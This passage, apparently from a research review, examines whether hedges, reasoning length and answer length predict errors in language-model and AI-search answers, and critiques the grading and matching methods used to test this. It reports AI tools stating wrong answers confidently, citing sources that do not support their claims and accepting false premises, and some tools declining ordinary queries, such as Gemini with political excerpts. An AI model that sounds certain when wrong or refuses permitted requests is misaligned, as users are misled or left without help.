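Other figures in the paper imply that about 80.5% of answers were right. If so, the reasoning contained a hedge for about 95% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63 when the presence of a hedge is used to predict an error. Hedges are so common in reasoning text that their absence is informative, whereas it was weak evidence in the final answers that Sadi and colleagues coded, where hedges were rare.

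The reasoning contained no hedges for 53.3% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.3% from Qwen3 4B and 0.9% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's share was seven answers, four of them correct. Claude and Gemini supplied only summaries of their reasoning, so their counts may partly reflect how the summaries were worded.

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, found a similar pattern in the short explanations that models give with their answers. Four models, including GPT-5, labelled what mathematics teachers said in class, for example as restating a student's words, and explained each label. Across 30,300 labels, the explanations for wrong labels contained more tentative words such as "might" and "could". A classifier that read the whole explanation predicted whether the label was right with an F1 of 0.83. The paper's other figures imply that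 always predicting the more common outcome would score about 0.70.

Hedges account for only part of that result. The classifier also learned words tied to particular labels, such as "verbatim" in correct explanations of restating. In the paper's example of hedging in a wrong explanation, "the measurement might not be the whole volume", the "might" is part of the student's idea, which the teacher was rephrasing, so it does not hedge the explanation itself.

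### The length of the reasoning

Wrong answers also tend to follow longer reasoning. *U-Space* (2026) reports median reasoning lengths for three models pooled, on four benchmarks including TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The median for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times the median for right ones. The two groups still overlapped heavily, so length is a poor guide to whether any single answer is right. In the tests by Pandey and colleagues, length had an average AUROC of 0.70, somewhat below that of their ratio of hedges to checks.

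The link between reasoning length and accuracy can disappear when questions are very hard. On Omni-MATH, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 6.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude with each additional 1,000 words of reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were nearly always wrong, length made no clear difference.

Studies disagree about whether longer output signals errors only in reasoning models. Wang and colleagues found that wrong responses were longer than correct ones in reasoning models, but almost the same length in general-purpose models such as GPT-4o-mini. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. On open-ended mathematics problems, the length of the whole output predicted errors equally well in both modes. The study's strongest result, an AUROC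 of 0.965 on one benchmark, came from a model with no reasoning training.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement with earlier work to question format, since the link differed between open-ended and multiple-choice tests. The results of Wang and colleagues may have another explanation. They compared responses to the same question, whereas an AUROC is usually computed across a whole benchmark. Across a benchmark, any model that writes more on harder questions will have longer wrong answers on average, even if length doesn't predict errors among responses to the same question.

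### Why reasoning might reveal what the answer hides

A final answer gives only the outcome of the reasoning. If a model is asked which currency is used where Billy Giles died, its reasoning might start with Belfast, switch to Dublin, return to Belfast and then settle on Dublin. These changes would make the reasoning longer and probably add a "wait" or a "maybe", but the answer might still be just "The currency is the euro".

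Training may widen the difference between hedges in answers and hedges in reasoning text. Human raters are biased against expressions of doubt, so training on their ratings discourages hedges in the text they rate, which is usually the finished answer. According to Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, reasoning models are rewarded in training for correct final answers and a suitable format, neither of which requires the reasoning to sound sure.

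*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) offers some evidence that the length of reasoning reflects difficulty. Five reasoning models wrote more on abstract puzzles that took people longer to solve, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. For DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, the correlation was −0.05. The correlations for the reasoning models are modest, but human solving times measure difficulty independently of the models' own errors.

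Individual doubt words are harder to interpret. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identifies the point in the reasoning where a model settles on its answer. In three models, sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after that point as before it. A "wait" may therefore be part of the model's style rather than a sign that it is reconsidering its answer. The word could still predict errors across many answers if models write it more often on hard questions.

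Counts like these show an association, but only an experiment can show that the words themselves affect the result. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) attempted such an experiment with nine models in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*. They first found phrases in the reasoning that predicted high confidence, measured as the probability a model gave to its chosen option. They then told the models either to avoid these phrases or to use them.

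If the phrases cause overconfidence, telling a model to avoid them should lower its calibration error, and telling it to use them should raise the error. For five of the nine models, both instructions lowered the error. Accuracy also changed greatly in some cases, falling from 62.0% to 25.1% when a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output avoided the phrases. The researchers conclude that the phrases affect confidence, but the instructions evidently changed much more than the wording.

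### Reasoning over supplied passages

The experiment by Ozaki and colleagues also comes closest to testing hedges with retrieval. Two of its five datasets, RACE and CosmosQA, supply a passage with each question. But the passages were matched to the questions in advance, so the experiment had no search step that could fail, and the analysis combined these datasets with others that have no passages.

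Their results also suggest that a word list made for one model may not work for another. The word "correct" was associated with higher confidence in Nemotron, an Nvidia model, but with lower confidence in Microsoft's Phi-4. In the Llama model, "wait" and "hmm" were associated with higher confidence, although Wang and colleagues had found such words more often in wrong responses. Both results can be true if the model is confidently wrong after a long search for an answer.

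A literature search found no study that tested whether doubt words or length predict errors when a model reasons over retrieved passages. These signals might predict errors well when the passages conflict or lack the needed fact, since a model could then spend longer comparing them and express more doubt. They might fail when a misleading passage suggests a plausible answer. Gemma2-9B answered "Trisha Yearwood" when its only passage was about the wrong album, and a reasoning model given the same passage might reach that answer quickly and without doubt words.

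Retrieval could also add hedging words and length unrelated to errors. A model given twenty passages has more to discuss than a model given five, whether or not its answer is right. If it writes that one passage "might be about a different album", a program would count a hedge even if the model was right to set that passage aside.

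## Audits of deployed AI search tools

Auditors have also looked for hedges in commercial products that search the web before answering. In the clearest test, ChatGPT hedged so rarely that its hedges could have flagged at most 11% of its errors. None of the audits reports hedge rates separately for right and wrong answers, so their results only set limits on the AUROC of hedging.

### Hedges in ChatGPT's search answers

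The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested eight AI search tools on 200 excerpts from news articles. The Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. It asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address of the article behind each excerpt. A Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

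ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled doubt in 15 responses. The 15 include hedges such as "it appears" and admissions such as "I couldn't locate the exact article." The published totals leave open how many of these responses were wrong. In the best case for hedging, all 15 were, so the hedges flagged 15 of 134 errors (11.2%) and no right answers. The formula for yes/no signals then gives:

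AUROC = (1 + 0.112 − 0) / 2 = 0.556

If all 15 hedges were in the other 66 answers instead, the AUROC would be 0.39. Even in the best case, discarding every hedged answer would lower the error rate only from 67% to 64%. The Tow Center gives no hedge counts for the other seven tools but reports that most rarely used qualifying phrases.

Hedges could have flagged an even smaller share of errors in an earlier test. The Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) asked ChatGPT to identify 200 quotes, and ChatGPT got 153 wrong or partly wrong. In one case it attributed a letter in the Orlando Sentinel to an article in Time. Only seven responses contained a hedge or an admission of failure, so these could have flagged at most 4.6% of the errors, for an AUROC of 0.52. The increase from seven to 15 in the 2025 test is small enough to be due to chance.

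OpenAI called the 2024 test "atypical", and the Tow Center acknowledges that its 2025 queries may not reflect how people normally use these tools. Hard tasks limit the AUROC that a small number of hedges can achieve, because 15 hedged answers can include at most 15 of 134 errors. They could include every error of a tool that got only 15 answers wrong. Easier questions would therefore allow a higher AUROC, but the hedges would still have to appear in the incorrect answers.

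### Tools that declined to answer

A refusal is a clearer warning than a hedge, but in the 2025 test refusals had little to do with whether a tool could find the article. ChatGPT never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler, the program that collects web pages for a search engine. Gemini declined when an excerpt seemed to be about politics, even if the publisher allowed its crawler.

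The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts, but they also gave more wrong answers. The Tow Center attributes the additional wrong answers mainly to the paid tools' tendency to give a definite answer instead of declining.

### Confident wording and unsupported statements

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, scored the tone of whole answers instead of counting hedges. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to AI search products, including 168 debate questions that assume one side of an issue, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model rated the confidence of each debate answer from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of 100 answers. An answer counted as overconfident if it scored 5 and presented only one side.

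The rating instructions reserve the top score for language that is "very clear and confident". A clearly written answer might therefore score higher than a muddled one that expresses the same certainty.

The researchers also had a language model check each relevant statement in the answers to all 303 questions against the sources listed with that answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5's ordinary web search and for five deep-research modes, which run many searches and write a long report. Copilot's deep-research mode is called Think Deeper.

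| Product and mode | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |

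Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research reduces overconfidence. Perplexity had the largest drop. In its ordinary search mode, more than 83% of debate answers were one-sided and more than 90% were very confident, so at least 73% must have been both. In its deep-research mode, only 5.6% were both. But 97.5% of statements in deep research were unsupported, compared with a reported 23–47% in the ordinary modes of Perplexity and You.com.

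Unlike the other product, where a more cautious tone came with worse support, GPT-5 was almost equally overconfident in both modes. Its share of unsupported statements, however, was 58.9% in web search and 12.5% in deep research. Copilot and Perplexity, the two products with the fewest overconfident answers in the table, also had the most unsupported statements. Six rows are too few to establish that cautious wording goes with poor support, but they don't suggest the opposite.

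The support figures are fairly rough. The language model's judgments correlated with human judgments at only 0.62. The researchers also couldn't read about 15% of the source pages, so a statement backed only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. GPT-5's 12.5% is particularly uncertain because the paper gives exactly 87.5% for three of that mode's other scores, which may be a copying error. Venkit and colleagues did not check whether any answer was correct.

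An earlier audit found that how useful an answer seems can be a poor guide to how well its citations support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 people rate answers from four search engines to 1,450 queries. On average, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. YouChat's answers were rated the most useful, averaging 4.62 out of 5, but its citations were the least accurate, with 63.6% supporting their sentences. Bing Chat's answers were rated the least useful, at 4.34, and its citations were the most accurate, at 89.5%. Across the four engines, the correlation between usefulness and citation accuracy was −0.96.

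Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because some engines copied more closely from their sources. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. The correlation is based on four averages that differ by less than 0.3 points in usefulness, so it may not hold between two answers from the same engine.

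Declining more queries didn't come with more accurate citations. NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the queries and the other three engines declined almost none, yet NeevaAI's citations were about as accurate as Perplexity's.

### Audits from 2026

A literature search found no audit after March 2025 that both counts hedges in AI search answers and checks whether the answers are correct, so it is unclear whether most incorrect answers from current products still contain no hedges. The newest audits show that search answers still contain few tentative words and that the products have become more accurate.

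For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and also collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in the AI Overviews. Words of certainty fell less steeply, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in the AI Overviews. The researchers conclude that search removes hedges while preserving expressions of confidence.

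Much of the first drop seems to come from longer answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 87 words without search and 140 with it, but the number of tentative words per answer barely changed, from about 2.2 to 2.1. The AI Overviews averaged 83 words and about 0.8 tentative words, so length doesn't explain their lower rate. But Google uses a different model and produced an overview for only 57.8% of the queries, so the difference may not be due to search. Even two tentative words per answer is far above the hedge rates in laboratory studies, which suggests that the word list includes many words that don't express doubt about the answer.

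In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy but not hedging. In February 2026 they tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories. Average accuracy was 88%, but it was about 71% in a one-day check without answer options.

At the same hedge rate, a more accurate chatbot's hedges could flag a larger share of its errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 29% of its answers wrong and hedges in 7.5% of all its answers, as ChatGPT did in the Tow Center's 2025 test. Its hedges could flag up to 26% of the errors, for an AUROC of up to 0.63. The maximum AUROC of 0.56 therefore doesn't carry over to newer products, but someone would have to count their hedges to find out whether they come any closer to the higher maximum.

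In 38.8% of errors, the chatbot found too little relevant material, so a hedge would have been appropriate. In another 32.7%, it found a related source with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but chatbots answered from English-language sources that gave 10–12%. Such an answer is supported by its source but counts as incorrect, so even a chatbot that hedged whenever its sources were inadequate would probably miss most errors of this kind. These shares are approximate because three language models classified the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them.

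A chatbot can also warn its user that the question contains a mistake. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT answered confidently without correcting the figure.

Suzgun and colleagues tested AI models on 100 news questions that contained a false detail. Gemini 3 Pro flagged or corrected the detail in 80% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 78%, Grok 4 in 59% and GPT-5 in 36%. Claude still answered 54% of the questions incorrectly. If both of its figures cover the same 100 questions, at least 32 of its 54 wrong answers came with a flag. That is a far larger share of errors than ChatGPT's hedges could have covered in 2025. But recognising the false detail can also lead to the right answer, so flags may be just as common in right answers as in wrong ones.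 The researchers also looked for flags in the model's reasoning, which a user may not read.

Other audits measure caveats that resemble hedges but have a different purpose. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on daily tests of leading chatbots over ten weeks, using 22 questions. Several models described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model could state the missing caveat about where a rule applies with complete certainty. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found medical safeguards in only 11% of overviews about baby care and pregnancy. When Google also showed a featured snippet, a short extract from a web page, it was inconsistent with the overview in 33% of cases. A safeguard can accompany a correct answer, so its absence is not a sign of error.

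### Repeated queries and unseen sources

The Tow Center ran each query only once per tool, although answers can change between runs. In its 2024 test, it asked ChatGPT twice about the same Washington Post article. It reports that ChatGPT first credited the New York Times and gave the wrong date, then identified the article correctly. A single run may therefore not reflect how often a question leads to a hedge or an error.

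Repeated queries could also show whether wording changes with the evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, reports that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources while the answers remained similar in language, which suggests that wording may not change with the evidence. If hedges are equally stable, readers can learn little from them about the sources behind a particular answer. However, the sources might have contained much the same information, in which case similar wording would be appropriate.

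The products change quickly. Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-5 in February 2026, and by April they were using GPT-5.4 to grade answers. A new model may hedge more or less than the old one, and a company can change the search system or instructions behind a product without changing its name.

Auditors usually see the links that a product cites, but not everything it retrieved. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) notes that some AI search engines answer from model memory alone, without a live web search. To find the cause of a wrong answer, researchers therefore need to know which passages, if any, the model received.

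## Answer length as a predictor of errors

Answer length has generally predicted errors better than hedging, which misses most errors because most wrong answers contain no hedge. Treating longer answers as more likely to be wrong often gives an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.75. This link can arise because longer answers contain more claims, any of which could be wrong. Models may also add filler when their uncertainty is high. Finally, some grading methods penalize long answers even when they are correct, which makes length seem a better predictor than it is.

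### Word counts against complex detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared answer length with several more elaborate ways of detecting errors, on about 11,600 questions from three datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered without retrieved passages, after seeing five example answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers by meaning. The table shows some of the AUROCs, averaged over the three datasets.

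| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations differ between sampled answers. For Mistral, the length of a single answer predicted errors better than perplexity and about as well as Eigenscore, but for Llama it was the weakest predictor in the table.

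The paper's claim that simple length statistics rival or exceed semantic entropy holds for average length on some of the datasets, but semantic entropy had the higher overall average score for both models. Average length and variation in length also require several sampled answers, which loses much of the reduction in computation and means that a reader who sees only one answer can't calculate them.

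Some of the complex methods may work partly because their scores track length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

The researchers counted refusals as errors, which may have made answer length a stronger predictor. A refusal written as a full sentence is long compared with a two-word answer, so length would identify many refusals, but a user can recognise a refusal without counting words.

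### Length and unsupported statements in RAGTruth

RAGTruth provides evidence from a setting closer to retrieval-augmented question answering. It collects answers to questions, summaries, and descriptions of structured data that language models wrote from supplied text. Human annotators marked the parts of each response that the supplied text contradicted or didn't support.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,959 of these responses from each of three models. It counted a response as an error if annotators had marked any part of it, so the label measures support rather than correctness.

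For Llama-2-13B, the error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. The number of tokens predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than that of any uncertainty measure in the study. Its AUROC was 0.70 for Mistral-7B and 0.60 for Llama-2-7B.

Within each fifth, length did little better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Low scores are to be expected here even if length itself matters, because responses in the same fifth have similar lengths. If the error rate rose in a straight line from the shortest response to the longest, averaging 27% in the bottom fifth and 85% in the top one, length would have an AUROC of about 0.75 over all responses but only about 0.56 within a fifth, in line with the reported averages.

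The mixture of tasks is a bigger problem. If descriptions of structured data are both longer and less reliable than answers to questions, length will predict errors across the whole collection even if it doesn't predict them among the answers alone. The length results combine all three tasks, so they can't rule this out. Agnimo and colleagues caution that their length groups do not isolate a causal effect. The three models are also small and date from 2023.

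### More claims, more chances to be wrong

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims then has a 23% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵). With 20 claims, the chance is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

This effect could explain the entire rise in error rate that Agnimo and colleagues found for Llama-2-13B. If every claim has the same risk of being wrong, the error rate rises from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth when the longest responses contain about six times as many claims. Counting the claims in each fifth would show whether the difference is that large.

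A different grading rule can remove or reverse the effect. In the same study, the three models also wrote long answers without retrieved passages for the LongWiki dataset. The grade combined the share of claims that Wikipedia supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.38, and one with 20 out of 40 scores 0.56. The researchers counted scores below 0.5 as errors, so only the shorter answer counts as an error, although half the claims are supported in both.

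Length predicted errors no better than chance on LongWiki, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50. The grading rule may be part of the reason. Another reason is that the answers barely differed in length, since more than 99% of Llama-2-13B's answers ran up to the 256-token limit.

### Padding when a model is unsure

Longer answers can also be a sign that a model is uncertain. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, tested this with 14 models and five datasets. They chose questions with reference answers of at most three words, told the models to be as concise as possible, and called any response of more than three tokens verbose. Four of the datasets included long source texts. In one, drawn from Natural Questions, the model received 30 documents with the needed one in the middle, similar to what a retrieval system might return if it found the right document along with many irrelevant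 ones.

GPT-4o's answers were verbose for 15% to 50% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Some verbose answers were vague. One model wrote "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset, and the correct answer was 3,029. Other verbose answers listed several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Models also repeated the question or added unrequested details.

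Each answer's score was its recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. With 30 documents, recall averaged 54.6% for concise answers and 45.3% for verbose ones. Across all five datasets, the gap averaged 12 percentage points. Extra words can't lower recall, so a grading penalty on length doesn't explain these results.

Verbose answers did better, however, in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. For example, with the 30 documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 59.0% when verbose and 55.6% when concise.

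Zhang and colleagues also found that uncertainty increased with length in all four models for which they measured it. They suggest that this begins with the first word. An uncertain model spreads probability more evenly across possible first words than a confident one does, and it may start with a safe choice, such as a word from the question. A sentence that starts this way usually can't end after two or three words.

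*The Illusion of Progress* offers another explanation, which is that after making a mistake, a model may add statements to keep its answer coherent, and some of those will be wrong too. Either process would make wrong answers longer. But the verbose and concise answers came from different questions, so some of the gap may arise because some questions were both harder to get right and harder to answer in a phrase.

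These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. A newer model that explains every answer in full would give long answers whether its confidence was high or low.

### Grading that marks long answers down

Many studies grade answers by F1, the word-overlap score that Lathkar used. It combines recall with precision, the share of the response's words that appear in the reference. If the reference is "Linda Davis" and a model gives the name in a correct 20-word sentence, precision is 2/20 and recall is 2/2:

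F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18

Researchers often count answers with a token F1 score below 0.3 as wrong. With a two-word reference, every answer longer than 11 words falls below that cutoff, however accurate it is. The wrong answer "Linda Ronstadt" passes with 0.5 because one of its two words matches the reference. Length would seem to predict errors very well under this rule, mainly because the rule counts long answers as errors.

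*The Illusion of Progress* found this problem with ROUGE-L, a similar measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Responses of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the 0.3 cutoff, whether or not they were right. The researchers then repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. After four repetitions, the AUROC for detecting errors on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

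In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied how such grading distorts comparisons between detectors. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, and graded the answers with seven scoring functions (automatic rules for deciding whether an answer is right). Four people also rated each of 450 answers.

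Their argument depends on whether the grader's mistakes are related to the detector's scores. If they are unrelated, they add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favour any detector. If the grader and the detector respond to length in the same direction, the grader's mistakes fall on the answers that the detector scores as doubtful. The AUROC then comes out too high, and more data won't correct it. If they respond to length in opposite directions, the AUROC comes out too low.

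A grader that wrongly fails long answers can make length appear to predict errors. Suppose a system gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each group is right. Length doesn't predict errors here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly fails 25 of the 50 correct long answers, it labels 125 answers as wrong, of which 75 (60%) are long, and 75 as right, of which 25 (33%) are long. The measured AUROC of length, using the formula for yes/no signals, is then (1 + 0.60 − 0.33)/2 = 0.63.

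Several uncertainty methods depend on answer length by construction. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer has 0.12. So a method that uses low probability as a sign of uncertainty will look better under a grader that penalises length. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so it gives both answers the same score.

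Santilli and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods changed with the scoring function. To decide which function to trust, they compared each one with the human ratings. A language model prompted to act as a judge agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.85). ROUGE-L F1 with the 0.3 cutoff had a kappa of only about 0.2.

Answer length predicted errors poorly when a language-model judge, the better grader, scored the answers. The correlation between length and correctness was about zero under the judge, compared with −0.5 to −0.7, depending on the cutoff, under ROUGE-L F1, which measures word overlap. Simple length counts were competitive with other methods under word-overlap scoring but ranked last under the judge.

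This conflicts with *The Illusion of Progress*, which also used a language-model judge but found AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 for the length of a single answer. The treatment of refusals may explain part of the difference. The five example answers may also contribute, since they set a standard length and make departures from it more noticeable.

In a third test, Agnimo and colleagues also tested length on short factual questions without retrieval, using a language-model judge and excluding refusals. The AUROC was 0.59 to 0.64, between the results of the other two tests. Length therefore probably helps predict errors in short answers, but less than *The Illusion of Progress* suggests.

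### What matching on length can show

Some researchers remove the influence of length by matching wrong answers with right answers of similar length. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, did this with retrieval-based answers before testing perplexity, and length alone then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. That figure confirms that the matching worked. It can't show whether length predicted errors beforehand, as an invented set of 160 answers illustrates:

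| Length | Right | Wrong | Right after matching | Wrong after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Long | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Before matching, 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones are long, so length predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.75. Matching keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each length and discards the other 80 answers. After matching, length has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even though it predicted errors in the original data.

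Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length can show whether another signal adds anything to length. A detector that works only because wrong answers are longer will do no better than chance on these matched answers, so one that still separates right from wrong must be using other information.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether a confidence score based on the first token of an answer merely tracks the answer's length. The researchers removed the part of confidence and length that correctness could explain, then correlated what was left. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, this shrank the correlation from about −0.14 to −0.03, so the two were linked mainly because wrong answers tended to be both longer and less confident. On TriviaQA, correlations of up to −0.18 remained, so the score was still slightly sensitive to length itself.

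Neither method measures how well length predicts errors. To measure this, researchers would have to leave answers at their natural length, grade them by meaning and report results separately for each type of question. Comparing several answers to the same question, as Wang and colleagues did, would also help to separate the effect of length from that of question difficulty.

### When a length threshold would help

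A length threshold makes the most sense when the question has a short answer and the prompt asks for one. A long response is then unusual, and may mean that the model was uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had a weaker model answer first, and if its response was longer than three tokens, a stronger, more expensive model answered instead.

To vary the cost, they also tested versions that passed on only some of the responses. At the same cost, choosing between the two models by length gave better results than choosing at random. With Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the combination outperformed either model alone. However, the researchers graded this test by F1, so some of the gain may have come from replacing long answers with short ones.

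A length threshold can help find responses that contain at least one error. Flagging the longest fifth of Llama-2-13B's responses in RAGTruth would catch about 30% of those with errors and 7% of those without. As a yes/no signal, this has an AUROC of about 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded in answers without retrieval. But longer responses take more time to check. If the risk of error per claim does not change with length, a reviewer will find no more errors per hour in long answers than in short ones.

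Exceeding a length threshold is a poor reason to discard an answer. If each claim has a 5% risk of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains on average 19 right claims and one wrong one. Four answers with 5 claims each have the same average totals when combined. Rejecting the long answer removes detail without making the remaining claims any more reliable.

Detectors based on confidence can also wrongly flag detailed answers. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports that its own detector gives more false alarms on the longest responses. Separate cutoffs for short and long answers would reduce these false alarms.

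A length cutoff may also fail when the questions or the model change. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays, without retrieval. Length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 overall but only 0.45 on targeted questions, where all the answers were short. The error rate was 59% in the shortest fifth of answers and 35% in the next fifth, largely because one model gave short answers that were often wrong. A company that used a cutoff from its other models would have missed most of that model's errors.

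## Experiments that change the retrieved passages

Counting hedges or words can show that confident wording is associated with errors, but not why. Some researchers have therefore changed the evidence in the prompt and measured how the model's confidence responds. In these experiments, passages that supported a wrong answer did the most damage, because small models relied on them about as much as on sound ones. Lathkar offers weak evidence for a more surprising claim, that giving a model one correct fact out of three makes it more confidently wrong. His main experiments score the wording of answers, whereas most of the others measure stated confidence, a number the model gives when asked. The two measures can disagree even within a single response.

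### Adding correct facts one at a time

MuSiQue includes the answer to each step of its multi-hop questions, and Lathkar used these answers to fill gaps in the evidence. He had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer each of the 160 three-hop questions from his main test, the group with the strongest reversal, under four conditions. The prompt contained the retrieved passages alone, or the passages plus one, two or three of the correct intermediate answers.

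He reports the chance that an answer to a question on which the graph system did better sounds more confident than an answer to one of the other questions. This reversal score is 1 minus the AUROC of doubt, so a score above 0.5 means that confident wording is misleading. With the simpler measure of hedges and named entities, the score was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

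Lathkar calls this causal proof that missing facts produce the reversal, because supplying all of them removes it. He attributes the rise at one fact to "anchored confabulation," in which a single confirmed link leads the model to complete the rest of the chain from memory.

The rise is small, however. Lathkar tested whether each score differed from 0.5, but not whether the scores differed from one another. Each score has a standard error of about 0.045, by a standard approximation. The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is about one standard error, and the fall from 0.613 to 0.536 is less than two.

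He also ran variations on the same 160 questions. Each row of the table gives reversal scores by the number of facts added.

| Model and measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, simpler measure | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Sonnet, full five-feature detector | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Sonnet, simpler measure, no passages | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Haiku, simpler measure | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
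| Haiku, full detector | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simpler measure | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4o, simpler measure | 0.644 | 0.564 | 0.529 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 0.730 | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.577 |

The score rises with one added fact in only two of the eight rows. For Sonnet, the rise disappears when the full detector scores the same answers. On that measure, average confidence goes up by 0.022 on the questions where the graph system did better and by 0.024 on the rest, so the added fact made the answers in both groups sound slightly surer. Haiku's score peaks at two facts on one measure and at one fact on the other. Lathkar attributes the later peak to a weaker model needing more facts before it commits to an answer, but that can't explain why the peak moves when only the measure changes.

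### A formula and a test with repeated retrieval

Lathkar generalises the result into a formula in which the number of facts that triggers the rise is the number of hops divided by three, rounded down. This gives one fact for three-hop and four-hop questions and none for two-hop questions. On two-hop questions, the score was flat, at 0.682 without facts and 0.676 with one. On four-hop questions, the formula predicts a weaker rise, but the score fell from 0.672 to 0.649. He counts the four-hop result as a confirmed prediction in the main text but describes it as flat in an appendix. The only chain length that showed a rise is the one he built the formula around. The formula also predicts a peak at two facts on six-hop questions, which he has not tested.

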